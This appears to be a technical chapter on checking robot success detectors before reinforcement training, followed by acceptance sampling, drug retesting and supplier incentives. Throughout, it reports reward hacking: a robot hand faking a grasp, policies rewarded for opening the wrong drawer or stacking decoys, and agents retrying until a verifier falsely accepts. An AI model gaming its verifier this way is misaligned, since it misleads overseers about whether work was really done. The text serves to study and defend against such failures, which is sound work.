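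## Testing a robot's success detector before training on it

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using rewards based on people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Krakovna and colleagues describe the case in their article on specification gaming. The case is dated, since the agent was primitive and its judges were people looking at a flat picture, but the AI models that often do the judging today can make the same mistake.

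A success detector is a verifier that judges from images or sensor readings whether a robot has done its task. For the sealed joint, it might be a camera above the fixture and a model that receives the camera's images and the instruction "press the shaft into the bore". Before training the robot on the detector's verdicts, an engineer needs to know which bad joints it would reward.

### How a model scores a recording

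*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind, built on a general image-and-text model with 4 billion parameters. Robometer takes an instruction and eight frames from a recording. For each frame, it estimates the task's progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the task is complete.

It learned to do this from more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot. In an expert's recording, the progress label rises in equal steps, so the fourth of eight frames is labeled 0.5. Failed attempts have no such labels, so training also uses pairs of recordings, and the model has to pick the one that shows the task done better. The correct choice is an expert's recording over a failed attempt, a recording of the right task over one of a different task, and a normal recording over one that runs partly backwards.

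Other models score recordings differently. RoboReward grades a recording from 1 to 5. TOPReward (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) needs no special training. It gives a general video model the recording and a statement that the robot completed the task, then uses the probability that the model's next word is "True" as the score.

### Why good results on recordings aren't enough

A common test is whether the score rises steadily during a successful recording. On recordings from unfamiliar scenes, Robometer's progress estimates have a correlation of 0.94 with the order of the frames. However, a score that only measured elapsed time would get a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues point out that a score can do very well on this test while ignoring the instruction completely.

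Liang and colleagues also used Robometer to train a real robot arm, and success on one task rose from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward, it reached only 55%. They attribute the difference to RoboReward's tendency to give top scores when the robot did the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. Robometer seemed to have corrected this problem.

Whether a detector is good enough depends on its use. Any of the four families of verifier that Wan and colleagues compare, from human judges to signals inside the policy, can help someone choose recordings to learn from or rank finished policies. For those uses, average accuracy is a reasonable guide, because nobody produced the recordings to get a high score. A detector that supplies the training reward, or decides when a running robot must stop, is subject to a search for its mistakes, and one rare mistake may make it useless.

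Wan and colleagues surveyed work up to early July 2026 and found almost no measurements of learned robot verifiers under such a search, but a later experiment provided some.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. The starting policy, learned from demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of 512 attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, which Luo and colleagues call a wrong-object failure.

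They then trained the policy further, using Robometer's final success probability as the reward. In comparison runs, the starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts were the same, but the reward came from the simulator's exact record of how far the middle drawer had opened. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Reward | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
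| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure, 1.6, is within the margin of error. All five training runs with Robometer increased both outcomes, so an engineer tracking only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

The problem also occurred on a physical arm with a full-size cabinet. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the true signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true signal. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards is about 4 to 25 percentage points, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size.

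To find the cause, Luo and colleagues rescored stored recordings with a different instruction. With "pick up the cup", nearly every score fell close to zero. With "open the top drawer", recordings in which the robot had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently distinguishes opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not one drawer from another. Its training data included recordings of the wrong task, but these were drawn from the whole collection, so probably few showed the same action on a neighbouring object. Luo and colleagues recommend adding such examples.

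### How an average hides the weak spot

Robometer looked accurate by the usual measure, AUROC, which was 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Now split the failures into W, the wrong-drawer failures, and N, all the others. Every pair of a success and a failure contains one or the other, so the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

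$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda)A_N, \qquad \lambda = \frac{|W|}{|W|+|N|}$$

There were 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, so λ is 0.17. Against the other failures, most of which made little progress, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914. Against wrong-drawer failures it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76, because the easy failures are so common that they hide the result on the hard ones.

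A pass/fail gauge can look good for the same reason. Suppose an engineer tests a camera on 100 bad joints, 90 with no shaft in the bore and ten with a folded seal. A camera that detects only missing shafts catches 90% of the bad joints but none of the folded seals. In gauge practice, the reference parts therefore have to include the defects the gauge must catch, and the results for each defect should be listed separately.

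### Which outcomes training makes more common

Wrong-drawer failures scored slightly lower than successes, so it may seem odd that training increased them. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard model of training. Let π₀ be the probability of each possible attempt before training, r the score of an attempt, and π the probabilities after training. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]$$

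The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A small β therefore means strong optimization pressure.

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^* = \frac{\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r gives r = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z, and substituting that into the quantity to be maximized gives

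$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β) and then rescales.

Here is an invented case with three outcomes, where every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score and β is 0.5:

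| Outcome | Share before | Score | Multiplier | Share × multiplier | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The average score before training is 0.38. Both drawers score well above that, so both become more common at the expense of the other failures. For light training, the rule is exact. If an outcome c has share p and average score r̄ with subscript c, and r̄ alone is the average over all attempts, then

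$$\frac{d \log p_c}{d(1/\beta)} = \bar r_c - \bar r \quad \text{at } 1/\beta = 0$$

An outcome therefore grows if it scores above the average attempt, even if successes score higher still.

Stronger pressure, meaning a lower β, increases the effect of the small difference between the two drawers' scores. With β at 0.1, the shares are 66% right drawer, 33% wrong drawer and 1% other. At 0.02, the right drawer's share reaches 94%. If the two drawers' scores were swapped, the wrong drawer would have 91% at the same β.

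Something like the swapped case happened in a more restricted experiment by Luo and colleagues. Their policy turns random noise into movements, and here training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. In two runs, training settled on the highest-scoring sequences. Successes out of 64 fell from 12 to 4 in one run and from 10 to 4 in the other, while wrong-drawer failures rose to 54 and 53. A drop in successes is at least easy to notice, whereas in the earlier runs successes rose along with wrong-drawer failures.

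The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviors occur, whereas training also produces new ones. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 original attempts to match the gain in Robometer's score, the formula predicted that wrong-drawer failures would rise by 7.2 points. Over eight training runs, they rose by an average of 10.2 points.

### A prediction made before training

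Because a rule is more convincing when it predicts results than when it explains them afterwards, Luo and colleagues tried theirs on a second task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it stacked the decoy instead of the right cube. The decoy's score therefore had to be compared with the score for a correct stack rather than with the average attempt. With a nearly red decoy in the second position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would increase. Training on Robometer raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them.

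When the two cubes swapped places, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and decoy stacks 0.52. The prediction was that decoy stacks would not increase, and they fell from 18% to zero. A third arrangement, which mixed nearly red and blue decoys, also went as predicted.

In the swapped arrangement, comparing decoy stacks with the average over all attempts, 0.34, would have raised a false alarm, so the choice of comparison matters. Researchers could also choose a comparison afterwards to make the rule fit, but Luo and colleagues fixed the stacking predictions before training.

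The check needs only attempts by the starting policy, labelled by outcome and scored by the detector. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The check was right in all nine main studies, and seven of those results were predicted in advance. But the studies cover only two tasks, and the check works only for kinds of failure that someone has thought to label.

### Removing the reward for the wrong object

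Training more gently only slows the increase in wrong-drawer failures, so the reward has to change. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues' repair uses the simulator to put every object not named in the instruction back where it started, then renders the pictures again and sends them to Robometer. In the new pictures, an attempt that opened only the upper drawer appears to have opened nothing.

The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true signal. Decoy stacks fell to zero in the stacking arrangement where they had reached 69%, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the pictures a second time without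 moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

Luo and colleagues tried a simpler repair, giving no reward whenever any drawer other than the named one moved more than 1 mm, but it failed. The starting policy had succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, and in 85 of those successes it had moved another drawer that far. Training on this rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

The reset erases any damage to other objects from the picture, so a robot that knocks over the neighbouring joint would look as careful as one that doesn't. The criterion must therefore still limit what the arm may touch. The reset also can't reveal a folded seal, because the seal is part of the named object and is hidden inside the bore.

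Another repair is to use labelled examples. Luo and colleagues started from a different drawer policy and trained it with a small classifier that had learned from 384 labelled attempts, many of them by policies from earlier rounds of training. The success rate rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-drawer failures did not increase.

### Perceived and true success

The check before training can't cover behavior that appears only later, so the engineer also needs to compare the detector's score with the truth during training. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors this way on 40 robot tasks. Each robot started with random movements and learned only from a detector's estimates of progress. For each task, they compared perceived success, the highest progress the detector reported, with true success, the highest real reward the robot achieved.

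GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, general models from 2025, failed mostly through high perceived success and low true success, a sign of reward hacking. Both measures were more often low in the failures of SOLE-R1, a model trained specifically for this job. Its scores correctly reflected the robot's lack of success but were too flat or noisy to learn from. The robot still reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1, compared with seven with GPT-5 and five with Gemini.

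Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 attempts by hand and attributed 42% of GPT-5's errors to detecting a success that hadn't happened, compared with 9% of SOLE-R1's. In some cases the general models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, much as people did in 2017. SOLE-R1's most common error was missing a brief event such as first contact. That would matter for the sealed joint, where a lip can fold in an instant.

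Including failed attempts in the training data made SOLE-R1 harder to exploit. When Schroeder and colleagues trained a version only on expert recordings, some with parts reversed, robots found more ways to get high scores without doing the task. Reversed recordings show progress being undone, but they don't show the many other ways a robot can fail.

The same limitation affects a cheaper remedy. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found that a robot learning to assemble a nut earned more and more reward from a vision model without ever succeeding. They had a second model rewrite the instruction repeatedly and tested each version on a few labelled demonstrations, cut off at different points. Their score for an instruction was

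$$\text{share of non-successes rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

The weight is small because false successes are so harmful in training. But with so small a weight, an instruction that makes the model reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the search was repeated from different starting points to avoid getting stuck there. The better instructions improved learning on several tasks. However, the non-successes all came from unfinished parts of good demonstrations, so the test set contained no errors like a wrong drawer or a folded seal.

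Wan and colleagues propose that developers report nine figures for a verifier. Six are for verifiers that select recordings or policies: the number of independent attempts, false positives and false negatives separately, the kind of attempts tested, agreement with human labels, calibration (whether scores match actual success rates), and the change in error on a new kind of robot. The other three are for verifiers used in training or at runtime: the change in error between the first and last policy, the number of false successes a deliberate search can find, and the share of the score gain that other verifiers confirm.

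This last figure is the ratio

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

where the lower term is the gain according to the verifier used in training, and the upper one is the gain according to a panel of verifiers that played no part in it. If the training score rises from 0.40 to 0.80 and the panel's from 0.40 to 0.50, the panel confirms a quarter of the gain.

The ratio is only as reliable as the panel. RoboReward gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, the same as the policy's successes, so it would have been a poor check on Robometer. A sensor on the middle drawer would have been a much better check.

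### Changing the words of the instruction

Many detectors also receive an instruction in words, which adds a source of error that a micrometer doesn't have. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how often rewording the instruction switched a model's grade for the same recording between failure and success. They took 2,390 recordings of real robots and wrote 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. Models graded each recording from 1 to 5, with 1 and 2 counted as failure and 4 and 5 as success.

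When the rewording switched from describing the action to describing the desired result, or the reverse, this happened for 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 9% and 11% with the two versions of RoboReward. Neither larger models nor models that reasoned before answering were reliably more consistent.

When 11 models each picked the best of 20 recordings, those that contradicted themselves more often tended to pick worse ones, with a correlation of 0.88. This doesn't prove that the wording caused the bad choices, because more consistent models are often more accurate in other ways too. But the pattern also held among three models with nearly the same average error.

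Averaging the scores over several wordings reduced the contradictions but didn't eliminate them. As in a gauge study, though, scores that agree can still share a bias. RoboReward was among the most consistent detectors in this test, yet it rewarded the wrong drawer. An engineer should therefore check that the score stays the same when the instruction is reworded and changes when the instruction names a different object.

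### Choosing the reference set

These results suggest a way to choose the reference set, the recordings on which an engineer tests a detector before training. Luo and colleagues' experiments support scoring each type of failure separately and comparing its average with the attempts it could replace. Staging failures on purpose is borrowed from gauge practice and rests on analogy. For the sealed joint, the steps are:

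1. List the ways in which an attempt could fail but still look right to the detector. Examples are a folded seal, a shaft in the neighbouring housing, a shaft resting on a metal chip, and an arm that blocks the camera's view of the bore.
2. Run the starting policy a few hundred times without training it. Keep every attempt, count each type of failure, and add any new types to the list.
3. Stage the failures that the policy didn't produce, ranging from slight to severe, with the same cameras and lighting. Thirty examples of a type aren't many, since a detector that rejects all thirty could still accept about 10% of such failures.
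4. Find out what really happened without using the detector, by measuring the depth, testing for leaks and cutting some joints open. Where a label depends on someone's judgment, have two people label the attempt separately.
5. Report the average score and the AUROC against successes for each type of failure. Calculate the overall average from the policy's own attempts only, because staged failures would distort it. If a type scores higher than the attempts it could replace, change the reward before training. A high score for a staged failure is also a warning, since training may discover that failure later.
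6. Score the recordings again with the instruction reworded, and then with an instruction that names the neighbouring housing.
7. Keep some recordings of every type out of any tuning of the detector. Once training starts, regularly inspect new attempts, especially the ones with the highest scores, and add any new type of failure to the set.

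## Deciding how much to inspect and what follows a rejection

Even with a detector that recognizes every kind of bad joint, a buyer must decide how many joints to check. The most reliable tests destroy the joint, so the buyer can run them on only a few from each lot. The consequences of a failed check also matter, because a supplier who can resubmit the same lot until it passes has little reason to improve it.

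### How often a plan accepts bad lots

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Telephone Laboratories starting in the 1920s. According to NIST, the US military drew up standard tables for it during the Second World War. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces the current international standard back to those tables.

The simplest plan consists of two numbers, a sample size and an acceptance number. Suppose a buyer tests 80 joints from each lot and accepts the lot if at most two are defective. If a fraction p of the lot is defective and the lot is much larger than the sample, the probability of acceptance is

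$$P_a(p) = \sum_{x=0}^{2}\binom{80}{x}\,p^x(1-p)^{80-x}$$

Plotted against p, this is the plan's operating characteristic curve. Some of its values are:

| Defects in the lot | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 2% | 78% |
| 3% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 10% | 1% |

The supplier cares most about the top of the curve, where a rejection wastes a good lot, and the buyer about the bottom. Buyers often ask at what defect rate a lot still has a 10% chance of being accepted. For this plan it is 6.5%, far higher than most people would guess from "at most two in 80".

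The size of the lot hardly affects these figures, so testing a fixed percentage of every lot is a bad rule. If a buyer tests 10% of each lot and allows no defects in the sample, a lot of 100 joints with 5% defects passes 60% of the time, while a lot of 1,000 with the same defect rate passes less than 1% of the time. A supplier who noticed this would ship small lots to get more of them accepted.

### Plans that allow no defects

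A buyer who wants strong evidence of a low defect rate may allow no defects in the sample at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 1%:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 straight passes, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. The same arithmetic applies to a robot, provided the presses tested are a random sample of those it will make in use. If each pass means running a joint for 2,000 hours, 299 passes would occupy a single test rig for 68 years, so the engineer needs many rigs or a faster test.

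A plan this strict also fails many good robots. A robot that ruins only one joint in 1,000 has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 presses. Allowing one failure raises the required sample to 473 presses, and allowing two raises it to 628.

The engineer has to choose among these plans before starting. Suppose someone plans 299 presses, sees one failure, and then carries on to 473 because the longer plan allows one. A robot with a 1% failure rate now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5.0% to 7.6%.

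### Why a single plan protects the buyer poorly

Suppose a supplier's process always produces 3% defects. The 80-joint plan accepts 57% of its lots and rejects the rest, but the rejected lots are no worse than the accepted ones; their samples just happened to contain more defects. Sampling can separate good lots from bad ones only if the lots differ in quality, so the buyer still receives 3% defects.

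The current standard, ISO 2859-1, addresses this by making each lot's inspection depend on the results of earlier ones. According to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the scheme is meant to use the "economic and psychological pressure" of rejection to keep the producer's average quality at least as good as the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average defect rate it treats as satisfactory. It is also meant to limit the buyer's risk of accepting an occasional poor lot.

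The AQL doesn't guarantee the quality of each lot, though people often treat it as if it did. With an AQL of 1%, the 80-joint plan still accepts 23% of lots in which 5% of joints are defective. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the new edition, says the AQL applies only to a scheme with rules for switching and stopping. It also warns that an AQL isn't a desirable level of quality.

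Inspection starts at the normal level. Tightened inspection makes acceptance harder, and reduced inspection uses a smaller sample. Under skip-lot inspection, the buyer accepts some lots without testing them. The first five triggers below come from SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a chart that predates the standard's 2026 edition. The last trigger comes from the final draft of that edition.

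| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two rejections in five or fewer consecutive lots |
| Tightened to normal | Five acceptances in a row |
| Tightened to discontinuation | Five rejections while on tightened inspection |
| Normal to reduced | A score for consistently good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | One rejection |
| To skip-lot | The ten preceding lots meet stated criteria |

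The 2026 edition keeps all of the older switches. ISO lists the skip-lot procedure among its main changes but doesn't mention new numbers for the other triggers, so the old numbers probably still hold.

To see what switching adds, suppose tightened inspection keeps the sample at 80 but allows only one defect. The first two columns of results below are chances for a single lot, and the last two follow from the triggers:

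| Defect rate | Accepted, normal | Accepted, tightened | Average number of lots before tightening | Chance that tightening ends in discontinuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 81% | 145 | 12% |
| 2% | 78% | 52% | 12 | 82% |
| 3% | 57% | 30% | 5 | 99% |

A single sample barely distinguishes a supplier with 1% defects from one with 2%, but the switching rules distinguish them well over a few dozen lots. The first supplier rarely moves to tightened inspection and usually returns to normal, whereas the second soon has to stop deliveries and fix its process. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, similarly lets the government stop accepting a product until the supplier has removed the causes of its defects. Sampling then restarts at the tightened level.

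Skip-lot inspection lets a supplier with a good record have fewer lots inspected, at some risk to the buyer. Under the 2026 edition's final draft, a supplier with a satisfactory quality system can qualify to have only two lots in five inspected. If the buyer still uses the 80-joint plan on those, a lot with 5% defects gets through 69% of the time instead of 23%. A supplier could therefore qualify honestly and then exploit the reduced inspection. The buyer has to pick the lots at random, since a supplier who knew which ones would go untested could put its worst joints in them.

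All of this needs a long series of lots. *MIL STD 105D*, an earlier version of the military tables, cautioned buyers of isolated lots to consult the operating characteristic curves. ISO has a companion standard for such lots, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), which is indexed by the quality level the buyer wants to reject instead of by the AQL. An engineer deciding once whether to deploy a robot is like the buyer of an isolated lot. The engineer can't tighten the inspection on a later lot, so the single test must be strict enough by itself.

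### Sorting a rejected lot or sending it back

If someone checks every item in a rejected lot and replaces the defective ones, rejection protects the buyer even without switching. Rejected lots then arrive with no defects, and accepted lots arrive with about as many as they were made with, so the average defect rate that the buyer receives is roughly

$$\text{average outgoing rate} = p \times P_a(p)$$

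Under the 80-joint plan, the average defect rate after inspection and sorting is never more than 1.7%, whatever the supplier sends. The worst case is a supplier with 2.8% defects. A supplier with 10% defects does less harm, because the buyer rejects and sorts nearly all of its lots. But sorting requires a test that leaves the joint usable, which rules out cutting joints open.

Resubmission without sorting does the opposite. If the supplier sends back the same lot and the buyer draws a fresh sample, a lot with acceptance probability P gets through in at most k tries with probability

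$$1-(1-P)^k$$

For the lot with 5% defects, three tries raise the chance of acceptance from 23% to 54%, and ten tries raise it to 93%, even if the supplier doesn't change a single joint. This is a good reason for the federal rule that a supplier must disclose an earlier rejection.

The problem is that each new sample replaces the old one. Suppose the buyer instead combines the three samples and allows six defects in 240, the same proportion as two in 80. The lot with 5% defects then passes only 4% of the time, while a lot with 1% defects passes 99% of the time. The ISO standard's double and multiple sampling plans also judge later samples together with earlier ones. Sampling again is therefore harmless, and often sensible, as long as the earlier results still count.

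ISO calls a lot's first inspection the "original inspection", to distinguish it from reinspection after sorting or rework. A buyer applying the switching rules should count only original inspections. Otherwise a supplier could earn five acceptances in a row by resubmitting lots that had already failed.

### Testing drugs until they pass

Drug makers can do the same thing in the laboratory by repeating a test on one sample. Suppose a batch has 89% of its stated strength, the lower limit is 90%, and the test's error has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The batch passes a single test 16% of the time. If the company may run five tests and keep the best result, it passes 58% of the time.

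The US District Court for the District of New Jersey considered this practice in 1993 in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, after the government accused the drug maker of releasing batches that failed their specifications. The government argued that a batch with a single failing result must be rejected unless the company can show that the result was invalid. The judge called this extreme, since it would apply even to one failing tablet in a million. Laboratories make mistakes, and one result isn't enough to judge a batch.

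But the judge also rejected Barr's own rule. When a first test failed and the laboratory found no mistake, two other analysts retested the sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits, Barr released the batch. The judge held that no fixed rule could suit every case, because the number of retests needed depends on the history of the product and the batch. Passing half or two thirds of the tests isn't enough to justify release. In a footnote, the judge relied on an inspector's testimony to add that three passes out of four, or five out of six, can't overcome a failure, though seven out of eight might.

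The judgment also requires the company to investigate before it retests. If an analyst used the wrong standard, a new test can replace the old one. If the company mixed the powder for too short a time, the failing result was correct, and retesting won't improve the drug. The company's procedure must also set in advance when testing ends and the company judges the batch.

The FDA took a similar line in its 2022 guidance, calling the practice "testing into compliance". It tells companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and to consider every result, including the failures, unless they find a laboratory error. It also warns against relying on averages, because results of 80%, 85% and 105% average 90% but suggest that something is wrong with the test or the drug. A company may still release a batch after an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5%, seven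 retests come out close to 99%, and a full investigation finds nothing else wrong.

The core of the rule is hard to dispute because it follows from the formula for repeated tries, but the case itself has been criticized. An article in BioPharm International calls testing into compliance the most significant abuse of statistics in this field, but says the court's "peculiar" conclusions and the FDA's response turned a minor problem into a major one.

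### An agent that may try again

A software agent or robot can often retry a task until a verifier accepts the result. If the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of bad results, and its mistakes are independent between attempts, 299 bad attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one false pass. This uses the same arithmetic as the earlier calculation for 299 straight passes.

A retry isn't always an abuse. Testing into compliance repeats the check on an unchanged product, whereas a robot that pulls out a badly seated shaft and presses it again may really have fixed the joint. Whether such retries do harm depends mostly on how often the agent can do the task at all. Let g be the chance that an attempt is good, and f the chance that the verifier accepts a bad one. If it accepts every good attempt, the share of accepted results that are bad is

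$$\frac{(1-g)f}{g+(1-g)f}$$

Suppose f is 10%. On easy housings, where 80% of attempts are good, 2.4% of the accepted joints are bad. On housings with a damaged bore, where 1% of attempts are good, 91% of the accepted joints are bad. Allowing more attempts doesn't change these shares, but it increases the number of accepted joints. With one attempt each, the verifier accepts about 11 of 100 damaged housings, ten of them wrongly. With unlimited attempts, it eventually accepts all 100, 91 of them wrongly. Unlimited retries therefore do the most harm on tasks that the agent can't do, where it should have given up and reported a failure.

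A verifier without random error, such as fixed code, gives the same verdict every time it checks an unchanged result, so resubmitting that result doesn't help. But an agent can vary its work, and if it sees the verdicts, its attempts are no longer independent and the formula may understate the risk.

The drug rules suggest some remedies. The engineer can fix the number of attempts in advance, record every attempt, and require a task that failed several times to pass a stricter or different check. If an attempt failed because a camera was blocked, the result of a repeated check can replace the first verdict. If the joint really leaked, the first verdict should stay on the record even if a second press succeeds. These remedies rest on analogy, whereas the formula for retries holds for any verifier whose errors are independent. How independent the errors of real robot verifiers are has to be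 measured.

### Letting the supplier choose its quality

So far the defect rate has been a fact about the supplier's process. In reality it is partly a choice, since better machines and slower work cost money. If the buyer pays w for an accepted lot and nothing for a rejected one, and making a lot with defect rate p costs c(p), the supplier's expected profit is

$$\text{profit}(p) = w\,P_a(p) - c(p)$$

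The most profitable defect rate is normally where the slopes match:

$$w\,P_a'(p) = c'(p)$$

At that point, a slightly worse lot saves exactly as much in production as it loses in expected payment.

In an invented example, an accepted lot earns $10,000 and costs $5,000 plus $20/p to make. A lot with 1% defects therefore costs $7,000 and one with 2% costs $6,000. The supplier's best choices are:

| Inspection | Most profitable defect rate | Expected profit per lot |
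|---|---|---|
| 80 joints, two defects allowed | 1.2% | $2,610 |
| 80 joints, one defect allowed | 0.85% | $1,160 |
| 80 joints, two defects allowed, three free tries | 2.2% | $3,920 |

Allowing three tries lets bad lots through and also gives the supplier a reason to make worse ones, an effect that the calculation for a fixed lot leaves out. Tightened inspection leads the supplier to improve its lots and cuts its profit by more than half. The supplier loses about $1,450 in profit on each lot under tightened inspection and must stay there for at least five lots. The switching rules therefore work as a fine of at least about $7,250, though the contract doesn't include one.

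Starbird (1994), in *The Effect of Acceptance Sampling and Risk Aversion on the Quality Delivered*, studied a richer version of this choice by calculating how a risk-averse supplier would respond to a buyer's sampling plan. In the model, more cautious suppliers delivered better quality. Suppliers with better processes didn't necessarily do so, perhaps because they could safely aim closer to the limit, like the robot that learned to stop short once its movements were accurate enough. Starbird concludes that sampling can be worth its cost even where it has no statistical justification, because the risk of rejection motivates the supplier, an assumption that also underlies ISO's stated purpose.

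The quality a supplier delivers depends on the contract as well as the inspection plan. In *Penalties, rewards, and inspection* (Starbird, 2001), the supplier minimizes its expected cost, and the penalty or reward that induces it to deliver the buyer's target quality depends on how the buyer inspects. Under sampling, penalties and rewards can substitute for each other. In *The Delivery and Control of Quality in Supplier-Producer Contracts*, Reyniers and Tapiero (1995) let the supplier choose its quality and the buyer choose how to inspect, and study how price rebates and warranty costs affect both choices. Such terms make the supplier pay for defects that inspection misses, so its incentive no longer depends entirely on the sample. In *Acceptance sampling in a producer—supplier conflicting environment*, Tapiero (1995) argues that traditional plans are limited because they treat inspection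 as a statistical test and ignore the interests of the two sides.

It also matters whether the buyer can commit to inspecting. A buyer who expects good lots would like to save the cost of testing them, and a supplier who foresees this has less reason to make them good. Wan, Xu and Ni (2013), in *The incentive effect of acceptance sampling plans in a supply chain*, compared a buyer who commits to a plan beforehand with one who chooses it at the same time as the supplier chooses its effort. In their numerical examples, both the plan and the supplier's effort depended strongly on whether the buyer committed beforehand and on how the two sides shared the losses from a recall.

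These mathematical models assume that suppliers calculate perfectly and know the plan. They show which incentives a contract creates, but not how strongly real suppliers respond.

### When cheating doesn't pay

The simplest useful result from such models is a condition for deterrence. Suppose a supplier can gain G by cheating on a lot. The buyer detects cheating with probability d, and detection costs the supplier F in total, including any lost payment, fine or future business. If honest work earns H and never leads to a penalty, cheating earns H + G − dF on average. Cheating therefore loses money when

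$$G < dF$$

that is, when the gain is smaller than the chance of detection times the penalty. If the buyer wrongly penalizes honest work with probability h, the two sides become H − hF and H + G − dF, and the condition becomes

$$G < (d-h)F$$

False alarms weaken deterrence, because a supplier who will often pay the penalty anyway loses less by cheating.

In the invented example, letting the defect rate rise from 1% to 5% saves the supplier $1,600 per lot. But the chance of rejection rises from 5% to 77%, and a rejection costs the supplier the $10,000 payment, so the expected loss rises by about $7,200 and cheating doesn't pay. If the supplier may instead resubmit a rejected lot at $300 a time until it passes, a lot with 5% defects needs 3.3 extra tries on average. Those cost about $1,000, so cheating pays under the same sampling plan.

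Penalties can't always meet this condition. If the buyer catches only one cheat in a hundred, the penalty must exceed a hundred times the gain, but a small company can't lose more than it owns. If the inspection can't detect a folded seal at all, d is zero and no penalty is large enough.

### What changes when the supplier is a trained policy

An agent owns nothing, faces no lawsuit and can't lose a contract. Yet the inequality applies to it in one respect more directly than to a supplier, because training raises whatever earns more reward on average. Suppose folding the seal saves time worth 0.1 in reward, and during training an engineer cuts open one joint in 50, chosen at random, and subtracts F from the score for each folded seal. Folding then earns more than an otherwise identical sound press unless

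$$F > \frac{0.1}{0.02} = 5$$

A reward is only a number, so a policy can't go bankrupt, and the engineer can set F at 5 or at 500.

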